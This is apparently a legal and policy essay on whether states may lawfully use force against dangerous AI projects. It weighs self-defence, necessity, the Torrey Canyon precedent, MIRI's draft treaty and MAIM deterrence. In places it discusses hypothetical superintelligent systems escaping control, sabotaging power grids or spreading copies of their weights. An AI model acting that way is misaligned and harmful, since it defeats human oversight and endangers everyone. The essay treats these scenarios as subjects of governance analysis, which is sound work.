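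American officials gave several reasons for attacking Iran again in February 2026. President Trump said Iran was going to attack first. Mike Waltz, the ambassador to the UN, presented 47 years of Iranian hostility as a series of armed attacks. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, suggested that Iran might have retaliated against American forces if Israel had attacked alone, but later backed away from that claim. On 10 March the government sent the Security Council a letter that again claimed collective self-defence of Israel, along with self-defence of the United States.

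Rubinstein's memorandum followed on 21 April. The State Department sends most statements to the press but only posted this one on its website, ThePrint reported. Rubinstein argued that the United States and Israel had been in an armed conflict with Iran since at least June 2025, that the ceasefire had only paused it, and that a state need not justify its resort to force afresh each time fighting resumes. He expressly declined to rely on an imminent Iranian attack. Israel similarly placed the killing of Ali Khamenei "within the context of an ongoing armed conflict".

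The reply in Just Security disputes both the memorandum's facts and its law. Trump himself announced an "Official END" to the war in June 2025, and in October the State Department listed it among eight wars he had ended. The memorandum also confuses the two bodies of law on war. An armed conflict can start with the capture of a single soldier, and once it exists, the rules on conducting attacks apply. But its existence does not determine who was entitled to use force. Russia and Ukraine were already in conflict in 2022, but nobody thinks this made Russia's full invasion lawful.

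Rubinstein's main authority also supports less than he claims. He quotes a 2016 speech by Brian Egan, one of his predecessors, who said that a state lawfully fighting an armed group need not reassess before every action whether an attack is imminent. Egan did not say that the state may stop asking whether force is necessary and proportionate.

The memorandum's list of earlier Iranian attacks has gaps too. It cites the missiles and drones that Iran launched at Israel in April and October 2024. The first barrage followed a deadly Israeli strike on an Iranian government building in Damascus. Iran justified the second by pointing to Israel's killing of a Hamas leader in Tehran and an Iranian general in Lebanon. The memorandum identifies no Iranian attack on either country between the June 2025 ceasefire and February 2026.

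The critics are right about the American case. Israel's case is somewhat stronger, because Iran had fired missiles at Israel and supported groups that were fighting it. But *The International Community at a Crossroads*, which accepted Israel's legal position in 2025, finds it hard to accept in 2026, after ceasefires with Iran, Hamas and Lebanon and damage to Iran's nuclear programme. Just Security has also published a dissent arguing that the critics' certainty does not always match the complexity of the facts.

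Governments were much more divided than lawyers. Canada, Australia, Ukraine and Albania supported the operation. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand avoided judging its legality but backed its aims. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said this was "not the time to lecture our partners and allies". Belgium's foreign minister conceded that the operation did not comply with the norms but called it justified for global security. Spain was the first EU country to speak clearly against it, and Italy and France also questioned its legality. China and Russia condemned the attack, while the African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's retaliation.

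These reactions are weak evidence that the law has changed. Hardly any of the sympathetic governments said that a state may legally bomb another to stop it acquiring a weapon. The sympathetic governments disliked Iran, needed American goodwill, or thought the legal question was secondary. A future attacker could count on similar tolerance only if its target were as unpopular.

### "Illegal but legitimate" and self-preservation

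The Belgian position resembles that of an independent international commission, which in 2000 called NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo illegal but legitimate. The Security Council had not authorised the bombing, but the commission thought that stopping the abuse of civilians justified it. Just Security's essay on the reactions to the 2026 war suggests that many Western governments saw the attack on Iran the same way. The regime had massacred many thousands of protesters in January 2026, and it had threatened to hit its neighbours if anyone attacked it. Governments that no longer regarded Iran as a legitimate member of international society were more willing to overlook an illegal attack on it.

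This approach at least keeps the rule in place, because the attacker admits to breaking it. Its weakness is that leaders disagree about what is legitimate. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* warns that China, Russia, India and regional powers can all use a precedent that the United States sets. Julian Ku, an American law professor, complains that the law can only label very different uses of force lawful or unlawful. The consequences can vary more than the labels, however. The Security Council condemned the Osirak raid but imposed no sanctions, which was one way to distinguish a limited raid from a war of conquest.

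For AI, the approach would work best against a government that had already lost international support. A respected democracy that hosted a reckless company would attract far more sympathy than North Korea would for running a secret ASI project, even though the danger could be just as large.

The argument from self-preservation goes further by denying that law can require a state to accept its own destruction. Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century Swiss jurist, held that a state's first duty was to survive. Nineteenth-century governments used this idea to justify preventive strikes and interventions in neighbouring countries. The Charter was meant to replace it with a narrower right of self-defence and a Security Council that would deal with threats. Traces of the older idea remain in the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion, in which the court could not decide whether using nuclear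 weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake.

In Israel's case, the argument is that Iran's leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades while building missiles and arming its enemies, that the Security Council had failed to act, and that the law required Israel to wait for an attack it might not survive. *The International Community at a Crossroads* takes this argument seriously but does not endorse it, because any government could abuse such a right. In August 1914, for example, the German chancellor defended the invasion of Belgium and Luxembourg by telling parliament that necessity knows no law.

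Self-preservation is the closest match to MIRI's own reasoning. The version of Article XII on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website describes ASI as a threat "to the life of all people", and a government that believed this would give little weight to a legal duty to wait. But the target would have the same right. A government might be building ASI because it feared that a rival would build it first and dominate it. Each side could then claim to be fighting for its survival, and the law would provide no basis for restraining either.

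### Why an ASI project does not fit self-defence

Article XII's opening declaration goes straight from the danger of ASI to pre-emptive self-defence, without identifying an armed attack.

Suppose a company trains a forbidden model because it expects to cure diseases and make money. It doesn't want to hurt anyone and believes its safety work is adequate. If it is wrong, the result could be a catastrophe in every country, but the company has not attacked any of them. The Chernobyl accident spread radioactive material across Europe in 1986, and neighbouring states did not treat it as a Soviet armed attack. International law requires states to prevent serious cross-border harm of this kind and to answer for it if it occurs. Lawyers disagree about whether an armed attack always requires hostile intent, and the Court's remark about the Iranian mines may have concerned only the evidence in that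 case. But even if intent is not required, an armed attack still requires one party to use force against another.

One reply is that the attacker would be the ASI itself. If a system were already sabotaging power grids or seizing weapons, a state would have a much stronger claim to self-defense, though it might still have to answer the argument that only states commit armed attacks. But this attacker does not exist before training finishes, and the drafters want to act before then because they doubt that force would work later.

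The case of a government that sought ASI in order to disarm its rivals would be much closer to the nuclear precedents. The last-window argument is strongest here. Scher and colleagues use "breakout" for an attempt to create ASI before anyone else can stop it. If a successful breakout would make a hostile government permanently impossible to resist, the last chance to resist would come before the system was finished. The attacker would still need evidence that the government meant to use the system for an attack. In the American statement on Osirak, even the capacity to destroy another state was not enough to justify a strike.

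Rubinstein's theory, the broadest that the United States has published, would not justify a strike on a laboratory in a friendly country either. His footnote concerns a "self-avowedly hostile actor", and his main argument depends on an existing war. A state that adopted his reasoning would be freest to attack its existing enemies, whether or not they had the most dangerous projects.

The draft's technical limits are also a poor measure of imminence. By the estimates in the November paper, 16 H100 chips would take about two years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same efficiency, 10,000 chips would take a little over a day. A large violation could therefore be complete almost as soon as anyone noticed it, but that speed would not show when an attack might follow.

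David Abecassis, one of the draft's co-authors, describes the agreement as a "defensive military coalition" of former rivals facing a common threat. That describes its politics well, but forming a coalition does not relax the legal conditions for self-defence. Members may defend one another once one of them has been attacked and asks for help. Until then, they have no more right to use force together than separately.

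The signatories could not reinterpret the UN Charter for everyone else through their declaration. States can settle a treaty's meaning by later agreement, but that normally takes all the parties, and the Charter has 193. If the signatories included the United States and China, and other governments accepted several protective actions without complaint, opinion about Article 51 might shift over the years, but the first state to act would have to do so under the present law.

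### The plea of necessity

Self-defence is a response to an attack, so it does not apply to an innocent developer. The plea of necessity does not require the other state to have done anything wrong. It excuses a state for breaking an obligation in an emergency, and the International Law Commission set it out in Article 25 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice accepts the plea as customary law, so the rule binds the United States even though it has left the Commission (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

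A state must meet every one of these conditions:

- the act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril;
- it does not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state or of the international community;
- the obligation in question does not rule out the plea;
- the state did not help to bring about the emergency.

The best-known test came in a dispute over dams on the Danube. Hungary agreed in a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build the dams together, but stopped work in 1989, citing environmental dangers. The Court ruled against Hungary in 1997. It was not convinced that abandoning the project was the only option, and it found that Hungary had helped to create the situation. But it said that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is already "certain and inevitable". This standard is far more generous than Webster's test, and the drafters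 of an ASI agreement could use it.

A state would have to prove that the danger was certain, not merely feared. The Commission allows for disagreement among scientists if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the danger. MIRI's researchers think that building ASI with present methods would probably lead to disaster, but many other experts dispute this. The state would also have to show that the particular project would lead to ASI. Crossing the treaty's training limit would not show this, since developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, by Scher and colleagues' count.

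The last condition could be a problem for the states most likely to enforce a ban. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and American and Chinese laboratories have published many of the methods that a forbidden project would use. A contribution bars the plea only if it is substantial, so selling a few chips might not be enough to bar it, but leading the field for decades might be.

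Ryan Manton's *Necessity in International Law* (2016) describes the plea of necessity as excusing a state that breaches a duty owed to another state in less peril. If the drafters are right, a state hosting an ASI project is in as much danger as its attacker, so stopping the project would serve the host's interests too. But a court would be reluctant to let one government make that judgment for another by bombing it.

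### The *Torrey Canyon*

Britain faced an emergency of this kind in 1967. On 18 March the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon*, carrying more than 100,000 tons of crude oil, ran aground on a reef between the Isles of Scilly and Land's End, outside British territorial waters. After other measures failed, the British government decided to bomb the ship and burn the remaining oil.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Ships that Changed the Law* describes how British forces used rockets and napalm as well as bombs. High tides put out the fire on the first day, and the bombing resumed the next morning. The International Law Commission counts the operation as a success, but Patrick Griggs writes in *Extending the Frontiers of Liability* that the government was mistaken in thinking the bombs would prevent pollution. The oil fouled both the British and French coasts, even though nobody resisted the use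 of force.

No government protested. Britain offered no legal justification, but it stressed the extreme danger and said that it had tried everything else, so the Commission treats the case as support for the plea. The case is weak support for Article XII, because the ship was already wrecked and leaking oil, and it was private property on the high seas. Bombing a data centre would mean attacking another country's territory over a harm that had not begun.

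The treaty that followed is more useful. Hansard's *Accidents at sea international law* records a British minister telling Parliament that an intergovernmental maritime body had set up a legal committee within weeks. This led to a 1969 convention, and *International Maritime Conventions Volume III* begins its history of that convention with the wreck. The convention lets a coastal state act on the high seas against a grave and imminent danger of oil pollution after an accident. The state must normally consult the ship's flag state first, and its response must be proportionate to the damage. Warships and other government ships on non-commercial service are excluded. States were willing to authorise emergency action against a private hazard outside anyone's territory, but not against one another's governments. A similar agreement could cover an abandoned or ownerless computing facility at sea,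 but not the projects that worry MIRI most.

### Why necessity cannot excuse an air strike

Even if a state met all the conditions for necessity under Article 25, Article 26 does not allow necessity or any other excuse to justify breaching a peremptory norm, such as the ban on aggression. A serious attack on a foreign data centre would almost certainly breach that ban.

Smaller measures, such as seizing one cargo of chips, may escape that bar but face another. The Commission's commentary explains that Article 25 was not written for conduct that other rules already regulate, and it gives the use of force as an important example. The Charter's drafters had emergencies in mind when they wrote Article 2(4), and they chose the exceptions themselves. A general plea of necessity would let states add an exception whenever none of the listed ones applied. Belgium invoked necessity for its military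 intervention in the Congo in 1960, but the Security Council did not discuss the case in those terms.

The plea of necessity is more useful to a government that breaks an economic obligation. It might close a foreign-owned data centre on its territory in breach of an investment treaty, or stop a delivery of chips that a trade agreement required. Argentina's experience after its financial collapse in 2001 suggests that the outcome would be uncertain. One tribunal excused Argentina's breaches of an investment treaty with the United States between December 2001 and April 2003, mainly under the treaty's emergency clause. Two others, ruling on claims from the same crisis, rejected its plea of necessity. Even if the plea succeeds, the obligation returns once the danger has passed, and the state may still have to pay for the losses it caused.

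## When is force necessary?

Self-defence has its own condition of necessity. The plea of necessity excuses a state that had no right to act, whereas this condition limits a state that already has the right. Article XII of the MIRI draft also requires protective actions to be "necessary", without defining the word. For an attack on a prohibited technology, necessity amounts to three tests:

1. No adequate peaceful alternative remains.
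2. Waiting would forfeit the chance to act.
3. Force can achieve the aim.

A government has to pass all three tests. Suppose it bombs a data centre on the last possible day, after every appeal has failed. The attack is still unnecessary if the developer has already sent copies of the finished model abroad and can run them there.

### What courts and legal manuals require

The International Court of Justice has applied the first test by looking at events before the attack. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the United States said it was defending El Salvador from rebels whom Nicaragua was arming. The Court found that the American measures began months after El Salvador had beaten back the rebels' main offensive, so they were not needed to remove the main danger. In the oil platforms case, the Court noted that the United States had complained to Iran repeatedly about mines and attacks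 on shipping, but never about military activity on the platforms, which suggested that it had not considered attacking them necessary. A government that bombed a data centre without first raising its concern would have similar difficulty showing that the attack was necessary.

*The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024) sets out the rules as a group of legal experts understood them. It is not binding, but it cites many statements by governments. Under the manual, a state may use force in self-defence only when, and for as long as, other means "will not be effective" in ending an armed attack. A state that spends weeks in fruitless negotiation while the attack continues does not lose its right to respond.

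The second test depends on what counts as imminent, which is disputed. Under the manual, a state may intercept an attack already under way, such as a missile in flight, but the manual reports no agreement on whether a state may act earlier, in its last window of opportunity to prevent an attack. Even governments that accept anticipatory self-defence agree that some threats are too undeveloped to justify it, and the manual calls force against those threats unlawful.

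Governments considered in 1946 whether breaking an arms control treaty could meet the second test. That December, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission reported that a violation of atomic controls "might be of so grave a character" as to give rise to the right of self-defence under Article 51. An American report of the same year, also cited in the manual, proposed that "armed attack" cover certain steps taken before anyone dropped a bomb. These are the closest official precedents for Article XII's theory, but the control treaty they were written for never came into being. They also concerned a weapon, whereas an ASI developer might have no hostile purpose.

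The manual has no separate rule for the third test, but it says that defensive force must be directed at ending the attack. Force that cannot help end the attack is unnecessary, however desperate the situation.

### Does last resort mean trying everything first?

A state may legally use force without first trying an alternative that it reasonably expects to fail, although "last resort", read literally, would require it to try every one. Judging that an alternative "will not be effective" means predicting its result. George Brandis, the former Australian attorney-general, described the requirement as having "no other reasonably available option". Lord Goldsmith, who had advised Britain on invading Iraq, told the House of Lords in 2004 that force must be a last resort.

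However, Graham adds that a state must pursue any viable peaceful option, even a slow or humiliating one, unless the result would come too late to matter.

Relying on forecasts is risky because the government making them often already wants to attack. If it distrusts the other side enough, every alternative will look hopeless. In 2003 Britain judged that peaceful disarmament had failed in Iraq while inspectors were reporting better cooperation. Trying an alternative, unlike predicting that it will fail, produces evidence that others can check. If a government asks to inspect a building and the owner refuses, it can show its allies the refusal.

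A reasonable standard would let a government skip a step only if it could explain why that step would fail or take too long. Others can test a claim such as "Sanctions would take months to affect the developer, and the run ends on Friday." The claim "They would never listen to us" is much weaker, unless the developer has already ignored similar requests.

### A run with thirty days left and a run with four

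The MIRI draft's deadlines show how much depends on timing. If one member suspects another of hosting a forbidden training run and raises its concern, the draft allows 36 hours to acknowledge the concern, 5 days to clarify, and then 24 hours to admit inspectors. The table shows how much of the run would be left at each deadline if the council took no time to decide.

| Deadline | Day | If 30 days were left | If 4 days were left |
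|---|---|---|---|
| Host acknowledges the concern | 1½ | 28½ days to go | 2½ days to go |
| Host clarifies | 5 | 25 days to go | Run ended a day ago |
| Host admits inspectors | 6 | 24 days to go | Run ended two days ago |

With thirty days left, the accuser has time to use the whole procedure. Even if the council debated for three days and the inspectors worked for five, the accuser would have its answer with 16 days to spare. It could then demand that the host stop the run and hand over the chips, and take the case to the Security Council. The accuser might reasonably expect sanctions to fail, since they would hardly hurt the host within 16 days, but it would make that judgement after inspectors had seen the site or been turned away. An attack on the first day would clearly fail the first test.

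With four days left, the run would end before the host had to explain itself. The accuser would still have peaceful options, even though the case for acting at once looks clear.

One option is to ask for an inspection immediately. Article X of the draft by Scher and colleagues lets a member request one on credible information and does not appear to require it to wait for the host's explanation. If the council agreed within a day, inspectors would be inside by the end of the second day, with two days left. In the 24 hours before they entered, officials from another member could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. If the host refused entry or the council could not agree, the accuser would know by the end of the second day that inspection had failed.

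The other option is to ask the host to pause. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, so a paused run can resume with little loss. An innocent host would lose a few days of computing time, and a refusal would be some evidence of a violation. Outsiders could partly check a pause by monitoring the site's power use and heat, which Scher and colleagues suggest as clues to a data centre's activity. Yet the draft gives nobody a clear power to order a pause while the facts are in doubt. The council can restrict AI activities once it has found a violation, but by then a four-day run would probably be over.

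Whether force is necessary also depends on what the accuser loses when the run ends. Dozens of existing models exceeded the treaty's training limit without causing a catastrophe. If the suspected model would be about as capable as those, missing the four-day deadline would lose little, because the council could order the model's deletion the following week. Waiting forfeits the chance to act only if the finished model could escape control, spread beyond recovery or give its owner a decisive advantage almost at once. The accuser therefore needs evidence of that danger as well as of the run.

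A government can also cause the urgency it cites to justify force. Its intelligence agencies might watch a run for 26 days and keep quiet to protect their sources, then report that only four days remain. Peaceful options would have been available for most of that time, and the government's failure to use them should not count as grounds for force.

### How the emergency exemption could swallow the rule

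Article XII's exemption for "emergencies and time-sensitive situations" would cover almost any violation by a serious developer. At the rate the November paper estimates, a cluster of about 2,000 H100 chips would cross the training limit in six days, the time the ordinary procedure takes to get inspectors into the building. That many chips would have cost roughly $60 million in 2025, and large AI companies own far more chips than that. The requirement to use force only as a last resort would therefore constrain governments mainly when they were dealing with small or slow projects.

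The exemption seems unavoidable only if one assumes that any training run over the treaty limit is dangerous. A run a hundred times larger than the limit would take about four months even on 10,000 chips. If dangerous systems require training on that scale, governments would usually have weeks to use the procedure, provided that they noticed the run early. If better methods made a 10²⁴ FLOP run dangerous, governments would not have that time, and the exemption would address a real problem. Nobody knows which situation a future treaty body would face. Scher and colleagues say they set the limit low because the scale of training that would produce particularly dangerous capabilities is unknown.

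The drafters recognise that their timetable may be too slow and that the five-day deadline may need shortening. Shortening it would be safer than letting governments skip the procedure. The council could also have a standing power to order a pause within hours, and a member preparing to attack could be required to request an inspection at the same time.

Article XII should also require the attacker to justify any step it skipped. The current draft does not require the attacker to explain in its public statement why peaceful means would have failed. The council would have a much better basis for its later review if the attacker had to commit to specific reasons at the time.

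### What force can stop

Force works best against hardware. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, and a handful of companies make most of them. The data centres that house the chips use huge amounts of electricity and give off heat, so they are hard to hide and, for now, hard to put underground. Destroying the chips stops a training run and removes capacity the developer would need to use the finished model at scale. Cutting the power also shuts the chips down, but only until someone repairs the line or brings in generators.

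As with nuclear programmes, an attack would achieve most against a project that depended on a single large cluster and whose government could not buy or make more chips. The length of the delay would therefore depend heavily on export controls.

Force cannot reliably delete every copy of a model. Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves, and even a very large model's weights fit on a portable hard drive. Once the developer has copied them to unknown places, an attacker cannot be sure that an air strike will destroy them all. Published weights are even harder to eliminate. DeepSeek and OpenAI have released the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B for anyone to download, and Scher and colleagues estimate that training these models took four to five times the computation their treaty would allow.

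Force also cannot undo the publication of AI methods. Millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and the papers describing the main techniques are public. The MIRI draft would restrict research into new methods, because Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to reduce the number of chips a dangerous system needs. They point out that people learn from far less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. If developers could train such a system on a few chips, or on many small clusters in different countries, attackers would struggle to find the targets. A small team using a different approach to AI might need only ordinary computers.

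Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, make timing harder still. With four days left in a thirty-day run, the latest checkpoint already contains most of the training. If the developer has stored it elsewhere, bombing the cluster only delays the project until it finds enough chips to finish the run. A strike in the first week would destroy the same hardware and leave only a much less developed copy. The second test is a reason to wait, since peaceful options may still work, but the third is a reason to attack early. No wording of Article XII can remove this conflict, although an early pause would ease it.

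A government also needs to be honest about whether it aims to stop one training run or to prevent ASI, because destroying a cluster may achieve only the first. If force can only delay ASI, its necessity depends partly on what the attacker will do with the extra time. A six-month delay could be very valuable if inspectors gain access or the host agrees to join the treaty, but it might leave everyone in more danger if the host rebuilds underground.

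### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists hope that the threat of force would make its use unnecessary. The best-known proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The reasoning runs as follows:

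1. A state that alone possessed ASI could dominate its rivals, perhaps by making their nuclear weapons useless. If it lost control of the system, it could destroy them and itself.
2. Rivals cannot trust its promises, so they have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds.
3. They have the means, because AI projects are vulnerable to hackers, saboteurs and missiles.
4. Each state therefore expects others to wreck any bid for dominance, and does not make one.

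The threatened attacks escalate in stages. A state would begin with covert operations that degrade a rival's training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only if those failed. After that, it could attack targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAIM works by pre-emption. A state disrupts a rival's project when it sees a threat, rather than waiting to be attacked. This differs from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff that the name recalls, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. The expectation of sabotage may deter a developer even if the saboteur cannot be identified.

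MAIM does not need a treaty, although its supporters want it to lead to one. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says something like it may be the default, and cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear research and American cyber operations against North Korea's programme as precedents. Without a treaty, each state would decide for itself when another's project had become intolerable. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that seeking total dominance through ASI can be considered an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. Current law does not support them, but they expect norms to change once governments understand the danger.

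### Could a rival see the project in time?

A threat works only if the state making it can tell when to carry it out. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, by Jason Ross Arnold, makes this the main objection to MAIM. Governments can't see rival AI projects clearly, and a sudden advance could catch them unprepared. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that developers themselves cannot predict how capable their next model will be. A model can also improve considerably after its main training through extra tuning and software that helps it work on its own. A foreign intelligence service would have to estimate both the model's initial capability and these later gains from outside the project.

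Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to ASI dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also want the threat of sabotage to push states into accepting inspections and location checks on chips, so that visibility improves.

The first part of the reply is true, but the threat still fails if rivals cannot see a project, whatever the reason, because they will attack too late or attack the wrong thing. The second part is circular, as MIRI points out. A state would need inspections to know when a rival had crossed the line, but it would be relying on the threat to attack at that line to obtain the inspections. MIRI suggests that the state could escape this problem by threatening assets not clearly connected with dangerous AI, which would amount to blackmail. States could also negotiate inspections in exchange for something they want, as Iran did in 2015, but they would then be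 relying in large part on an agreement rather than on the threat of force.

### Where is the red line?

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, has no trigger for retaliation that everyone would recognise. Hendrycks proposes using "intelligence recursion" as the trigger, in which a fleet of AI systems does AI research with no human involvement. But AI systems take over research gradually, so a developer could approach that point in steps too small to justify an attack. MIRI also thinks this trigger comes dangerously late, since a recursion might produce overwhelming capabilities before anyone could respond.

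AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) saw the same difficulty. They were divided over whether red lines for autonomous research would work, and even supporters saw problems in applying them. One participant said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. Another, who used to work at a leading AI company, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Both remarks apply to a limit on computation. Inspectors can measure computation and have less to argue about, but a harmless run can exceed the limit and a dangerous project might stay below it.

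Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested that threat by taking down the power grid. Governments can clarify their limits through regular talks and use mild sabotage as a warning. They also say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce ASI, which would leave time to respond.

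This is a fair answer about deterrence, since a cautious government will avoid anything a vague threat might cover, but it is less satisfactory about necessity. If nobody told a developer clearly what to stop doing, an attacker can hardly claim that the developer refused. A warning delivered by sabotage is already an attack, or close to one, so it cannot count as a peaceful alternative.

MIRI would put the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published seven months later does roughly this. Earlier lines are easier to monitor and give everyone more time, but they are further from any actual harm. A government that bombed to enforce one would find it much harder to show that waiting was too dangerous, so early lines suit inspections and export controls better than air strikes.

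### Can sabotage do more than delay?

Deterrence by denial persuades a government that its project will fail, while deterrence by punishment persuades it that the consequences will outweigh the benefits even if the project succeeds. MAIM relies mainly on denial, and MIRI doubts that sabotage can achieve this. Developers track training closely, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier checkpoint. Malicious software would have to spread across different kinds of hardware run by different companies, and operators could switch off the power before it reached everything. Even Stuxnet damaged only a small share of the centrifuges at Natanz.

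The same essay reports that in tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. The sabotage slowed both projects but did not stop them, and the essay's author had not yet seen even air strikes halt AI development in an exercise. A few games are weak evidence, as the essay acknowledges, because the result depends on what the organisers assume about sabotage.

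Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, make a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A government that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, which is about what it would lose in an attack, so it may as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful even if it only changed how the government proceeded. Tying sabotage to the riskiest methods, especially recursion, would make safer ones more attractive. Defending against attack would also take money and time away from research.

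They are right that a partial effect is worth having, but it falls well short of preventing ASI, which the MIRI draft needs. The effect also depends on projects remaining easy to attack, and a government that took the threat seriously would start protecting its data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which supports deterrence as an alternative to a race, warns that projects may become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. Only the threat of missiles would then remain, a situation the paper calls dangerously unstable.

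Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like an escalation. If a rival hardened its project anyway and refused to negotiate, they would take this as confirmation of hostile intent. That inference is risky because the defences that keep out a foreign saboteur also keep out criminals and terrorists trying to steal the weights. A responsible developer has good reasons to strengthen them, and may not want its safety to depend on a rival's judgement about when to attack.

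### Escalation and the alternatives to threats

If sabotage fails to stop a project, the saboteur has to accept the failure or escalate. MIRI expects states to drift from denial towards punishment, including attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI. Rehman's group worries that bad intelligence could lead states to attack too early. Either kind of attack could start a war between nuclear powers that is more destructive than most outcomes of the AI project.

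Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rational states would escalate in any unregulated race to ASI. Russia, which has a weak AI programme and a large nuclear arsenal, might prefer outright war to letting a rival win. A ladder of responses that both sides knew in advance would at least give each side chances to back down. This is their best argument, because it compares MAIM with a realistic alternative. But a ladder helps only if both sides interpret each step the same way, and covert sabotage is a poor signal when the victim cannot tell it from an engineering fault.

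The argument also assumes that the only options are threats and an open race. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's progress in AI. The country would make its own AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

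These proposals are relevant to the first test. According to the manual on the use of force, a state facing a cyberattack may have to consider whether better security would be enough. Similarly, if a country could protect its nuclear deterrent and power grid against a rival's AI, it would not need to bomb the rival's data centres. It is unknown whether such defences would hold against a far more capable opponent, but a government that had not tried to build them would have trouble claiming that force was its only choice.

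Resilience is a much weaker answer to MIRI's central fear, that nobody could control ASI. A hardened power grid might deter a foreign government, but MIRI's researchers do not think any defence would hold against a system smarter than all its opponents. Two governments could therefore agree on every fact about a training run and still disagree about whether a peaceful alternative remained.

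## How much force is proportionate?

A government that has shown force is necessary must still limit how much it uses. It might have good reason to bomb one cluster of chips but not to wreck a country's electricity grid. Article XII of the MIRI draft requires protective actions to be "proportionate" and has the executive council check afterwards whether they were. The draft does not define the word, and international law uses it for three different rules.

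### Three rules with one name

| Rule | What a state must weigh | What it weighs that against |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality of the resort to force | All the force it uses in self-defence | The armed attack, or the force needed to stop it (lawyers disagree) |
| Proportionality of countermeasures | The loss it imposes on the violator without using force | The injury it suffered and the gravity of the breach |
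| Proportionality in attack | The civilian harm it expects from one attack | The military advantage it expects from that attack |

A state can obey one of these rules and break another. Suppose a country loses a patrol boat to an enemy gunboat and responds by sinking the enemy's entire navy at sea. The raids kill no civilians, so each satisfies proportionality in attack, but the campaign as a whole goes far beyond what one lost boat could justify. A raid on a single data centre could do the reverse, using little force overall but killing hundreds of patients in the hospital next door.

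The International Court of Justice (1996) confirmed in its opinion on nuclear weapons that force which is proportionate as self-defence must also comply with the law of armed conflict. In *A plea for a right of Israel to self-defence*, Van Steenberghe (2023) argued that governments should treat Israel's campaign in Gaza as self-defence, because the law of self-defence would then restrict the campaign in addition to the rules on conducting attacks. Green and Waters (2015) argued in *Military Targeting in the Context of Self-Defence Actions* that the law of self-defence also limits which targets a state may choose.

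Countermeasures may not involve force. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that Nicaragua's alleged arming of rebels in neighbouring countries could have justified only "proportionate counter-measures" by those countries. The United States, as a third state, could not take countermeasures on their behalf, especially not by force. A government that wants to bomb a data centre must therefore satisfy the rule on self-defence, however serious the treaty breach.

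### Matching the attack or achieving the aim

The limit on self-defence is older than the UN Charter. In the *Caroline* dispute, Webster also required Britain to show that its forces had done "nothing unreasonable or excessive", a passage that Graham quotes. Lawyers agree that the limit exists but disagree about how to measure it. David Kretzmer's *The inherent right to self-defence and proportionality in jus ad bellum* (2013) describes two competing tests. The "tit for tat" test compares the scale of the response with the scale of the attack. The "means-end" test compares the force used with the force the defender needed to achieve a lawful aim.

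A limit based on what defence requires can be looser or tighter than tit for tat. If an invader kills five soldiers while seizing an island, retaking it might kill five hundred. Tit for tat would forbid the operation even if the defender had no other way to end the occupation. But if an enemy kills five hundred people with a single missile launcher, defence may require only destroying the launcher, while tit for tat would allow far more killing.

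The means-end test seems more appropriate to Kretzmer, because self-defence is lawful only for the sake of its aim. Britain similarly required force to be "proportionate to the aim" in its 2018 argument for striking Syria, quoted in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026).

Kretzmer points out that proportionality is hard to judge because people disagree about which aims are legitimate. In Graham's manual, the aim is to end the armed attack, including any occupation, and retaliation does not count. A text in JUSTICE, a lawyers' association's journal, holds that a state may also act against the attacker's capabilities. On that view, a country hit by one missile could argue for destroying every factory that makes such missiles.

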